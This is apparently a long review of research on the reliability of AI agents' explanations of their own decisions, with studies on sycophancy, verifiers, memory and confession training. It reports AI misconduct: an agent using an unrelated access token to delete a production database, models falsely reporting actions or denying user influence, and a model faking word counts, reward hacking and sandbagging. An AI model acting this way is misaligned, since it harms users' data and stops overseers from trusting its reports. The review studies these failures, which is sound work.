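In April 2026, an agent explained a serious mistake after its user had discovered it. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports founder Jer Crane's account of what happened. During a routine task, the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that also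 held the backups. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had assumed only the staging copy, which developers use for testing, would be affected. It had not checked whether other systems shared the volume or read the hosting company's documentation. "I guessed instead of verifying," it wrote. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* linked the reply to the obsequiousness of chatbots.

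In its confession, the agent named two checks that could have prevented the deletion, but only after Crane had discovered the damage, and his question probably made clear that something had gone badly wrong. We don't know whether the agent would have run either check if he had asked "Are you sure?" before the deletion.

### Fluent self-criticism

For the authorship study described earlier, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee used three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest wrote about season tickets for ice hockey, so anyone relying on stereotypes about age would probably mix them up.

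In 603 sessions, the six models matched each answer to an age and gender, stated their confidence, and explained their choices after learning the correct matches. The first two columns of figures come from sessions that presented the answers without an introduction. The last column covers all 603 sessions, including some that introduced the answers as coming from a college biology exam and others that reminded the model that writers adapt to their audience.

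| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

DeepSeek V4 made fewer correct matches than the 33% expected from guessing, and attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. Yet its explanations contained far more self-criticism than any other model's, including the admission that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of adolescence. Of its 114 explanations, 108 began by thanking the user.

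Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not correspond to the quality of its judgment. This conclusion depends heavily on one striking example, DeepSeek V4. Among the other five models, the three most accurate mentioned stereotypes more often than the two least accurate. The study therefore shows that an agent can criticise itself fluently and still judge poorly, but it doesn't establish that self-criticism is generally uninformative.

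Another result supports Lee's scepticism about DeepSeek V4. When Lee reminded the models beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. The reminder did not help DeepSeek V4, even though it could describe the problem very well afterwards. Its accuracy went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Lee acknowledges that the study used only three texts on one topic in one language, and that it had no human participants for comparison, so the task may be hard for people too. The count of stereotype mentions captures only vocabulary, and some models took part in fewer sessions than others. The AI tools Lee used to process the data also made errors, including a fabricated code review and an altered answer key. Lee says human checks caught these errors before publication.

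The most important limitation is that no session tested what a model did after explaining its mistake. Each session started without memory of earlier ones, so DeepSeek V4 had no chance to apply what it had said. Lee suggests showing a model the same texts in a new order within the same session to see whether it judges them better after naming its bias.

### Changing an answer under challenge

A user who suspects an error may argue for a different answer instead of asking the agent to check its own. The agent may then abandon a right answer, and the change can look as though it has discovered a mistake. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models abandoned right answers when a user questioned them.

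Basta and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models can tell a valid correction from a false one. The user pushed for a wrong answer when the model was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. The messages were the same in both cases and contained no argument. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise ("I'm a board-certified specialist in this exact area"), cited a textbook without saying what it contained, or repeated the demand.

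To separate good judgment from stubbornness, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, and z converts each rate to a position on the standard normal curve. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, however often the model gives way. GPT-6 Luna gave way to a claim of expertise in 61% of cases when the user was right and 7% when the user was wrong, so its d′ was about 1.75.

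Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Before that, it had changed only 4% of its right answers when asked to double-check.

Citing textbooks was particularly effective at getting the models to change their answers. When the user was wrong, the textbooks did not exist, and the models could not look them up. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave way to 97% of these invented citations and 93% of the genuine ones that accompanied a right answer, so a user has no reason to think its new answer is better when it changes its answer after a citation. Stronger wording had little effect, and the GPT-6 models were less likely to give way to the more forceful messages.

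GPT-6 Luna's reaction to a challenge gives some evidence of whether its answer is right. When the user claimed expertise, it kept 93% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones. By the odds formula, a kept answer would raise a user's confidence from 60% to 78%, compared with only 61% after a request to double-check. But when the model was wrong, the user in the experiment always proposed the right answer. Real users could do this only if they already knew the right answer or guessed it.

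The models' stated confidence was also no help in identifying doubtful answers. Basta and colleagues had hoped to group questions by confidence, but the models mostly gave figures between 83 and 99, even for wrong answers.

After each conversation, the researchers asked whether the user's message had changed the model's answer and why. Most models that had given in to the user acknowledged the user's influence. The main exceptions were Ministral 14B and Ministral 8B, which denied it in 16% and 31% of cases where they had abandoned a correct answer. If such a model also claims to have found an error in its original reasoning, its account is false, because the original answer was correct. These percentages are less reliable than the others because human coders often disagreed about whether an explanation credited the user.

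Models that give way to users on answers do not necessarily give way on actions. In a second study, the same seven models worked as customer support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama, never made the change without this confirmation in 960 conversations each, despite similar pressure from users. These agents had a clear rule and could read the result of the identity check in the conversation, whereas the models in the question-answering study were given no information about whether the user was right. However, the customer support study tested only one type of request, so agents might do worse with less explicit rules.

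The other two models made different mistakes. Ministral 3B sometimes changed the address without confirmation, mostly when the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B told 20% of properly verified users that it had changed their address when it had not.

Basta and colleagues also tried telling three of the models to change an answer only if it failed a re-check or the user gave a sound argument. This mostly made GPT-6 Luna and Llama change their answers less often. When a user claimed expertise, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections instead of 99%. Ministral 3B's behavior barely changed. A model that cannot check answers well can follow such an instruction only by accepting fewer corrections, including valid ones.

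### Checking moves against the rules

Agents do better when a separate program checks their decisions against the rules of the task. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents on opposite sides of a simulated table had to work together to sort objects into four corner bins. Each agent could reach only two of the bins and knew only some of the rules, such as "these two objects belong in the same row", but together they had enough information to work out where every object belonged.

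On each turn, an agent could move an object, share a rule or ask its partner for information. The researchers also ran versions in which the agents could share but not ask, ask but not share, or do neither. They trained small models to play and tested them on 300 new games with four to six objects.

The verifier was ordinary software that needed no training. The model proposed four possible actions each time, and the verifier selected the first one that passed its checks. It rejected moves that were physically impossible and messages that repeated known information. It also combined the rules the agent already had to derive new ones. For example, if A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. A move that contradicted any of these rules failed, but the verifier did not show the agent which rule the move broke.

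The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in the version that did best under each condition. Rule errors are the share of moves that showed a misunderstanding of the rules.

| What the agents could do | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Rule errors without verifier | Rule errors with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% | 38.4% | 25.3% |
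| Share only | 37.0% | 65.3% | 35.5% | 22.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 94.3% | 29.8% | 20.7% |

The verifier raised success rates by about 10 to 40 percentage points in every condition and for every model. The agents also had up to four attempts at each move, but extra attempts help only if there is some way to choose between them. The verifier relied on rules the agents already knew, so the agents often proposed bad moves that they had enough information to reject. The laboratory agent made the same kind of mistake when it booked 16:00, even though it had mentioned the two-hour limit itself.

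Communication had a less consistent effect. Without the verifier, 60% of the information that agents shared was redundant, even when they could also ask questions. Agents that could ask questions generally did better than those that could only share, perhaps because it is easier to notice what you don't know than to guess what your partner needs. Pairing agents with different abilities also caused problems. When one could only share and the other could only ask, they succeeded in 41% of games, even with the verifier.

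Agents that could not communicate had the highest success rate in the table, but their version of the model, unlike the other three, wrote out no reasoning. Silent agents that did reason succeeded in only 38.3% of games without the verifier. Peng and colleagues think the successful silent agents had memorised likely moves and otherwise relied on trial and error. About 30% of their moves still showed that they misunderstood the rules, so solving the puzzle was poor evidence that an agent understood it.

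In 360 games that 30 people played with these agents, the silent agents succeeded about as often as those that could share and ask (91% compared with 92%) and took about as many steps. But the silent agents had almost twice as many placements rejected (3.6 per game compared with 1.9), and participants found them the most confusing.

This study shows that a program with the right rules can catch errors that an agent makes despite knowing those rules. Such a program could have rejected the 16:00 booking, but someone would first have had to rewrite the two-hour limit stated in the conversation as a rule that software could apply. Nobody asked the agents to explain their moves, so the study doesn't show whether a verifier would make self-explanations more accurate.

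## How does domain knowledge in the conversation affect the self-explanation?

The laboratory agent had stated the two-hour limit itself but still booked 16:00. The domain knowledge in a conversation consists of facts, rules and expert statements like this limit, as opposed to what the model learned in training. In other conversations, such a fact is missing or wrong.

No published study seems to have asked agents to explain their decisions after dialogues that differed only in how much domain knowledge they contained. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on related questions, such as whether agents apply rules they have just read and whether they notice that a stored fact was only a rumour.

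Domain knowledge in the conversation could give the agent facts to cite, which can make its self-explanation more specific whether or not the decision was right. It could also give the agent rules for testing its conclusion. But false or incomplete knowledge can lead the agent to a wrong conclusion and then help the agent defend it.

### Four versions of the booking

In each version below, the sample is again fully thawed at 13:00, and the true limit is two hours later. The versions differ only in the information the conversation contains about the limit.

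| Limit in the conversation | Slot booked | What the agent might say | Result of checking the slot against the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, and the agent applies it | 14:00 | "It thaws by 13:00 and stays usable until 15:00" | Passes, rightly |
| Two hours, but the agent only cites it | 16:00 | "It will have thawed, and I allowed for the two-hour limit" | Fails, rightly |
| None | 16:00 | "It will have thawed by then" | Passes, wrongly |
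| Four hours, which is false | 16:00 | "It thaws by 13:00 and stays usable until 17:00" | Passes, wrongly |

Anyone who does the sum can find the mistake from the transcript alone if the agent cites the limit without applying it. But if the limit is missing or false, someone has to consult another source, such as the laboratory's protocol.

The explanation based on the false limit is as clear as the one for the correct booking, and its only error is the premise. Its arithmetic is right, it recounts the steps accurately, and it may give the real reason for the choice.

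An agent that never reads about a time limit for using thawed samples might still know from training that they deteriorate. It could therefore ask how long this sample lasts, but it couldn't answer that question from training alone if the limit is specific to the laboratory.

Users will probably find an explanation that mentions the two-hour limit more convincing than one that mentions only thawing, even when both defend 16:00.

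### More facts to cite

In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) tested whether discussion improves agents' statements. Agents with different worldviews, such as that of an Indigenous rights activist or a technology enthusiast, debated problems with no agreed right answer over several rounds. Depending on the condition, they could store notes, search the web and write reflections on the discussion. Some could also use their reflections to revise parts of the self-description in their later prompts, but the underlying models did not change.

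Afterwards, the agents answered a common set of questions, and their answers were compared in pairs. Agents that had revised their own prompts consistently beat those that hadn't, in three tournaments and with both models, Qwen3-30b and o4-mini. Qwen3-30b improved more and came close to or passed o4-mini's starting level. Bailey also reports that agents took up new ideas after criticism, contradicted themselves less and gave richer justifications.

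This is some evidence that a conversation can give an agent more to cite. But the questions had no correct answers, so a well-argued statement could win a comparison whether or not it was true. The successful agents had reflected on the discussion as well as taken part in it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the knowledge itself. Bailey also didn't ask the agents to explain an earlier decision. The result suggests that a conversation could help the laboratory agent give a fuller account of the booking, but not that it would help the agent choose a better slot.

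### Rules that help an agent correct a mistake

A program can check the answers in booking and recipe tasks. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) measured how much agents benefit from learning which rule they have broken. The agents had to convert recipes by sending requests to an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The API enforced rules that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes or a requirement to use a particular certified brand of gluten-free flour. If the API rejected a recipe, the agent could retry up to five times.

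The researchers compared three kinds of error message. The generic message said only that the recipe had failed. A more informative message named the broken rule in plain English, for example that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine. The fullest message also gave the correction, such as the replacement ingredient, in a form the agent could copy into its next request. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

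| Model | Generic error | Broken rule named | Broken rule named and correction supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Even the generic message told the agents that they had made a mistake, so the gain of 30 to 50 percentage points from naming the rule shows the value of the rule itself. The total gain of 43 to 87 points is less relevant here because it includes the effect of giving agents the answer.

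Naming the rule helped most when the agent could work out the correction from it. Three tasks required exact scaling, such as from four servings to 6.5. No agent solved them with the generic message, but four to nine of every nine attempts succeeded when the message explained that the amounts had to be exact. But if a rule requires a certified brand, an agent can't work out the name of such a brand from the rule. In a task with this requirement and two others, none of nine attempts succeeded when the message named the broken rules, while seven succeeded when it supplied the corrections.

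The two-hour limit is like the scaling rule in that the agent can do the calculation once it knows the limit. But in the recipe experiment, the API reported each failure. The laboratory agent gets no error message, so it would have to think of running the check itself.

The experiment was also small. Each percentage comes from 30 attempts, three at each of ten tasks. Attempts at the same task are likely to have similar results, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if all 30 attempts were independent. In a second test, on refunds and billing disputes, naming the broken rule barely helped. Agents succeeded in 47.8% of attempts, compared with 45.6% after a generic error. Supplying the correction raised success to 100%. The researchers wrote the rules for both tests, and it isn't clear why plain explanations helped with recipes but not with refunds.

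### Facts and rules that agents fail to apply

An agent can get the answer wrong even when the conversation contains all the information it needs. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) tested eight models on 800 travel problems, such as calculating a group's hotel bill or finding the last train that would arrive before sunset. Each problem was presented both as a single question with all the data attached and as a conversation in which the user asked the question after an assistant had looked up the same data.

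The problems were fairly easy when asked as single questions, and most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1. Scores fell substantially in the conversations, even for large models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models had the same facts in both forms, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

The researchers changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find what affected the scores. Adding several turns to the single questions lowered scores, and merging the user's requests into one message raised them. Removing the tools often raised scores too. Asking a model to act as a friendly travel assistant lowered scores for about half the models. The models also wrote much shorter replies in the conversations, even without an instruction to be brief, so they wrote out less of their working.

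Kartáč and colleagues then read the replies to problems that a model had solved as a single question but not in conversation. Several of the errors resemble those in the laboratory example:

- Qwen3 30B named a train as the last to arrive before sunset, which it correctly gave as 19:01, and then gave the arrival time as 19:35. Qwen3 4B even pointed out that its suggested train would arrive after sunset, then offered to book it.
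- DeepSeek V3.2 had to take 60% off a fare of £28.70. It mentioned the discount correctly but multiplied the fare by 0.6, giving £17.22 instead of £11.48.
- Command A quoted a hotel bill of £1,024 and then listed charges of £750, £365 and £73 to justify it. These add up to £1,188, but the model wrote that they came to £1,024.
- Qwen3 30B claimed that trains ran every 30 minutes, when the correct interval was 60. It then listed departures at 30-minute intervals, inventing every second one.

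In the last two cases, the model gave its answer before the supporting calculation or evidence. Four of the eight models often did this when calculating amounts. Once the model had written "£1,024", it could make its listed charges match that total only by adding them incorrectly. An agent that explains itself after a dialogue has always given its answer already. The invented trains show that a model may change the facts to fit its answer even when the correct facts are in the same conversation.

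These examples show what can go wrong, but Kartáč and colleagues did not count how often each error occurred. The models also gave their explanations as part of their answers, and might have reconsidered an answer if asked about it directly. The researchers left out models that reason at length before replying because they considered them too slow and expensive for this kind of service, though such models might do better.

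### Explanations in a more complicated game

In poker, players gain information as a hand goes on. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to study how explanations change as a situation becomes more complicated. Six language models played Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Players first bet on two private cards, then bet again as shared cards appear in three stages, called the flop, the turn and the river.

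Before each action, the agent wrote a short explanation and committed to a move. It could see an estimate of its chance of winning and the profiles of its opponents it had built during play. Language models then judged whether each explanation was consistent with the state of the game and the chosen action. They classed an explanation as "rationalised" if it contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification or left out beliefs that should have mattered. A program also applied a simpler set of fixed rules.

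| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the model judges | Rationalised, according to the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% |

According to the model judges, the share of rationalised explanations nearly doubled at the flop and then changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as a situation becomes more complex and contains more information.

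We can't conclude that agents explain themselves worse because they know more, since later decisions are also harder and more money is at stake. The judges classed 77% of the explanations for high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 38% for other actions, and high-risk actions were more common late in a hand. The judges were also less reliable after the flop, so some of the increase in rationalised explanations may be due to their errors.

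The study also uses "faithful" in a different sense from the one so far. The judges compared each explanation with the cards, the odds and the action, none of which directly shows what drove the decision. If an agent misread its odds and honestly described that misreading, the judges could class the explanation as rationalised. The results are therefore better evidence of explanations becoming less accurate or less complete than of agents misreporting their real reasons.

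The researchers also tested causation directly by changing one number in an agent's profile of an opponent, such as its estimate of how aggressively that opponent played, and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The agent changed its action in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of the shifts went in the expected direction. Knowledge in the context can therefore influence a decision as well as give the agent something to cite. To judge a particular explanation, researchers would need to check whether the agent mentioned the opponent's aggressiveness in cases where changing that number altered its action.

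The agents gave all of these explanations before they acted, so they had no completed move to justify. The models were also relatively small or inexpensive ones from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An agent that reasons correctly may still be working from a false premise, and software can create one by accident. Many agents use memory products, which save facts from a conversation for later sessions. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that two of these products, mem0 and LangMem, can turn a tentative or outdated remark into a firm statement.

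In Kwon's main scenario, an agent decides whether a colleague called Alice may use various systems. Early in a long conversation, someone mentions, with no intent to deceive the agent, that Alice has been promoted to admin. This was once true, but she has since gone back to the much more limited role of viewer. When the same conversation included the correction, both memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated her role, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When it didn't, both stored a flat statement that Alice had been promoted to admin, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

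Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. Every model granted 81% of the requests when the prompt said "Alice's clearance is admin", and the rate was the same with a forged reference to a "system of record". When the prompt said Alice was "probably" an admin, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, but most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement of fact. The source mattered much less than the wording, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was more cautious when the prompt attributed the claim to a user.

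Kwon measured decisions and did not ask for explanations, but the consequences for explanations seem clear. An agent that later has to justify Alice's access can read only that she is an admin. It will probably give this as its reason, which will match both its record and the real cause of its decision. It can't report that the claim was old or uncertain, because the memory product removed that information. Similarly, a technician might write, "I think thawed samples last about four hours, but check the protocol." If the agent's memory stores only "Thawed samples last four hours", the agent could defend the 16:00 booking without expressing any doubt.

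Labelling the stored claim "unverified" made some models more cautious, but others ignored the label. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions in the access scenario, but only because the agents referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was right. When agents could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly without referring any requests. However, Kwon made sure that the directory was accurate, which users can't always assume of a second source. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, built the scenarios by hand, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in real use.

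False information may be even harder to spot when the agent's explanation leaves it out, as happened with the planted expert opinions described earlier. A laboratory agent misled by the false four-hour limit might write only that 16:00 "fits the sample's schedule". The user would then have no reason to look up the limit.

### What agents learn from users' reactions

Conversations also contain information about the agent's performance, because users accept some answers and correct others. An agent that learned from these reactions could use its explanation to warn users, for example, that it often gets time limits wrong.

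In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out from feedback which subjects they are good at. Each of 18 models took part in 50 sessions of 50 questions, drawn from 20 subjects such as anatomy and formal logic. Another model played a user with expertise in three subjects. In those subjects, the simulated user was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it was supposed to accept right answers and some wrong ones, and to express uncertainty about other wrong answers.

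After each session, the model read the record of questions and feedback and estimated its accuracy in each subject. The researchers scored these estimates with a measure they call Capability Boundary Fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − average of |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy| across subjects

Suppose a model estimates that it got 90% right in biology and 60% in formal logic, but the true figure is 80% for both. The errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15, so the fidelity is 0.85.

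Each model also guessed its accuracy without seeing any history. These guesses were usually better than the estimates based on feedback. Only three of the 18 models scored higher after reading the session. Qwen3.6-Plus improved from 0.719 to 0.821, but GPT-5.5 fell from 0.858 to 0.844 and GLM-5 from 0.904 to 0.568.

The quality of the feedback explains much of this, at least for the stronger models. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a correct verdict on every answer, its fidelity was 0.989. When they reversed 30% of the verdicts, it fell to 0.715. A simple method that counted positive and negative reactions across all of a model's sessions lost more fidelity to missing feedback than to wrong feedback. Correcting the wrong reactions raised its average fidelity from 0.852 to 0.886, and filling in the missing ones raised it to 1. A session contained only two or three questions per subject on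 average, so a single misleading reaction could distort an estimate considerably.

When the researchers told the models their accuracy in each subject and asked them to report it, all 18 repeated the figures exactly. An agent can therefore accurately report its reliability if the conversation states it, yet fail to infer it from users' reactions. If nobody has told the laboratory agent how often its bookings are right, a claim such as "I rarely make scheduling mistakes" may reflect a general impression from training, or that few users have complained.

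Real users may give better or worse feedback than the simulated ones. The study also gave the models some help by providing organised records with each question labelled by subject. An agent in an ordinary conversation would have to identify without such labels that several corrections concerned time limits.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

In an ordinary conversation, domain knowledge affects both the agent's decision and its explanation. If agents that know the two-hour limit give better explanations, that may just be because they made better bookings. Researchers could separate the two effects by fixing the booking in advance and varying only the domain knowledge in the conversation.

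They would first generate many bookings with different thawing times, limits and available slots, so that a program could calculate the right answer to each. For each one, they would then write a conversation that ends with a booking, which would be right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The same booking would appear in several versions of the conversation, as the table shows for the laboratory example.

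| Knowledge added to the conversation | Example | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the thawing time | Baseline for the other versions |
| True but irrelevant facts | The sample's volume and storage box | Whether more material makes the agent more confident |
| The true limit | Two hours | Whether the agent withdraws more wrong bookings than right ones |
| A false limit that is too long | Four hours | Whether the agent defends wrong bookings more often |
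| A false limit that is too short | Thirty minutes | Whether the agent withdraws right bookings |

After each conversation, the agent would explain the booking, decide whether to keep it and state its confidence. The researchers would score these separately, checking the agent's account of the steps against the transcript, its decision against the calculated answer, and its confidence against how often its decisions were right. They would also record whether the agent mentioned the limit.

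Suppose there are 200 right and 200 wrong bookings, and that without the limit in the conversation an agent withdraws ten of each. Half of the 380 bookings it keeps are still wrong, so keeping a booking is no evidence that it is right. With the true limit, the agent withdraws 100 of the wrong bookings and 20 of the right ones. Now 180 of the 280 bookings it keeps are right, or 64%, so it has used the limit to test its bookings. But if its explanations for 80 of the 100 wrong bookings it keeps mention the limit, and it is more confident in them than it was without the limit, then the limit has also helped it defend mistakes it didn't catch.

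The domain knowledge in the conversation must not give away the answer. In an early version of Canedo's experiment, some of the plain-English error messages and task descriptions contained the correction. The plain messages then seemed to work about as well as the messages meant to supply the correction. In the booking experiment, it would be fair to tell the agent "Samples last two hours after thawing", but not "Use the sample before 15:00", because that gives the agent the deadline it should work out itself.

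The versions should also have the same number of turns and similar lengths, since Kartáč and colleagues found that extra turns alone can lower accuracy, so the version with no added knowledge would need neutral small talk. Kwon's results suggest stating the true and false limits with equal confidence, then testing hedged wording separately. The researchers would need about 385 different bookings for each combination of knowledge and correctness to estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points. Repeating a few bookings many times would not be a good substitute.

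An important weakness of this design is that the researchers would choose the booking, so the agent would have no reasons of its own for its explanation to match. In a second stage, agents would therefore choose the slots themselves, and the researchers would rerun each conversation with a different limit. If an agent books 16:00 whether the limit is two hours or four, the limit probably made no difference to its choice, even if the agent cites the limit in its explanation.

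## What makes self-explanations more reliable, and how should people use them?

The laboratory agent might have explained its booking better if its developers had trained it to admit mistakes, if its memory had linked to the original evidence, or if someone had been likely to check its claims. Researchers have tested versions of all three ideas, and so far each tends to improve one part of a self-explanation, such as the account of the steps, without improving the others much.

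### Training models to confess

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

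In one task, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the real counts were different. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI had deliberately used a weak judge, and during training the model learned to fool it with tricks like these labels. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

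Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that confessions work because telling the truth is easier than keeping up a lie. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward in the main answer. But in the confession, the model only has to show how it fooled the tests, which a judge can easily verify. If the judge would believe a false denial half the time but accept a true admission more often, honesty earns more reward.

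This argument assumes that the model knows it cheated. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. The laboratory agent probably did not notice its mistake either. Having to list the constraints might lead it to compare 16:00 with the two-hour limit, but only if it includes that limit in the list.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't measure what share of the misbehaviour went unconfessed. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

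Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to state plainly that it had failed a requirement and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, so it doesn't seem to produce many false confessions.

One test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, seemed to show the opposite. The model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, it recounted its steps accurately, admitting that it had submitted wrong answers, but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

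Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that tried to detect whether something like a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The evidence that confessions improve recall of broken rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make stated reasons more faithful. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation for training.

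### Training models to predict their own behaviour

In a 2026 project, other researchers tried to improve the reasons directly. They had an AI agent search for a model's surprising responses and then edit the prompts until it found what caused each one. For example, one model kept misreading the range of a simple function, and the error almost disappeared when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

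The researchers used these findings to train models on two tasks, predicting whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour and writing an open explanation of the cause. Training on predictions worked better. It improved both models tested, even on questions with planted hints, which the training had not covered. Training on open explanations produced a notable improvement in only one combination of model and test. The resulting explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but made stronger models' predictions worse.

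When the researchers trained a Llama model on the behaviour of a Qwen model of similar size, it predicted the Qwen model's behaviour as well as the Qwen model did after the same training. The gains therefore did not depend on a model's privileged access to itself. The training seems to teach general facts about how a model behaves, which another model can also learn.

A user may therefore learn more from a narrow question than from "Why?" For example, the user could ask the laboratory agent whether it would still have booked 16:00 if that slot had come first in the list. Without special training, the agent's answer may well be wrong, as the experiments on decision boundaries showed, but the user can check it by reordering the slots and running the agent again.

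### Training models to state their uncertainty

Reinforcement learning can also change how models state their confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aimed to match a model's stated confidence to its "intrinsic confidence", which they estimated by sampling several responses and measuring their consistency. If the laboratory agent booked 16:00 in 11 of 20 attempts and 14:00 in the other nine, its intrinsic confidence in 16:00 would be about 55%. An agent that reported this figure would give the user a useful warning.

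During training, the model writes several responses to each question, with a confidence score for every sentence. The main reward depends on how closely these scores match the intrinsic confidence. The model also predicts what share of its scores will match to within a set tolerance, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

self-judgment score = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

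Suppose three of a response's four confidence scores are close enough, a share of 0.75. If the model predicted a share of 0.95, its self-judgment score is 1 − 0.20² = 0.96. If it predicted 0.25, its score is 1 − 0.50² = 0.75. When a response has better confidence scores than its group's average, training multiplies that advantage by one plus the self-judgment score, which is 1.96 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. The model therefore learns most from responses in which it gave good confidence scores and accurately predicted how good they were.

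Liu and colleagues report that this feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. They trained on a single dataset, but results also improved on tasks outside it, and accuracy did not fall. A separate model then turns the numbers into phrases such as "probably", so developers can adapt the wording to different readers without repeating the training.

However, the training mainly rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches how consistently it gives an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. If the laboratory agent booked 16:00 in 19 of 20 attempts, a stated confidence of 95% would match its intrinsic confidence, even though the booking would let the sample spoil. The training also includes a smaller reward for calibration in the usual sense, and Liu and colleagues say their method preserved that calibration. The method should therefore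 help most with errors that a model makes only some of the time, and can do little about the consistent errors that also remained when the model was asked to double-check.

### Linking lessons to their evidence

Agents that save lessons from earlier tasks usually keep the lesson but not the record it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model traced 52% of these failures to a saved lesson that the agent had followed. In 20%, the lesson itself was wrong. For instance, according to one saved rule, a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the run that produced the rule contradicted this.

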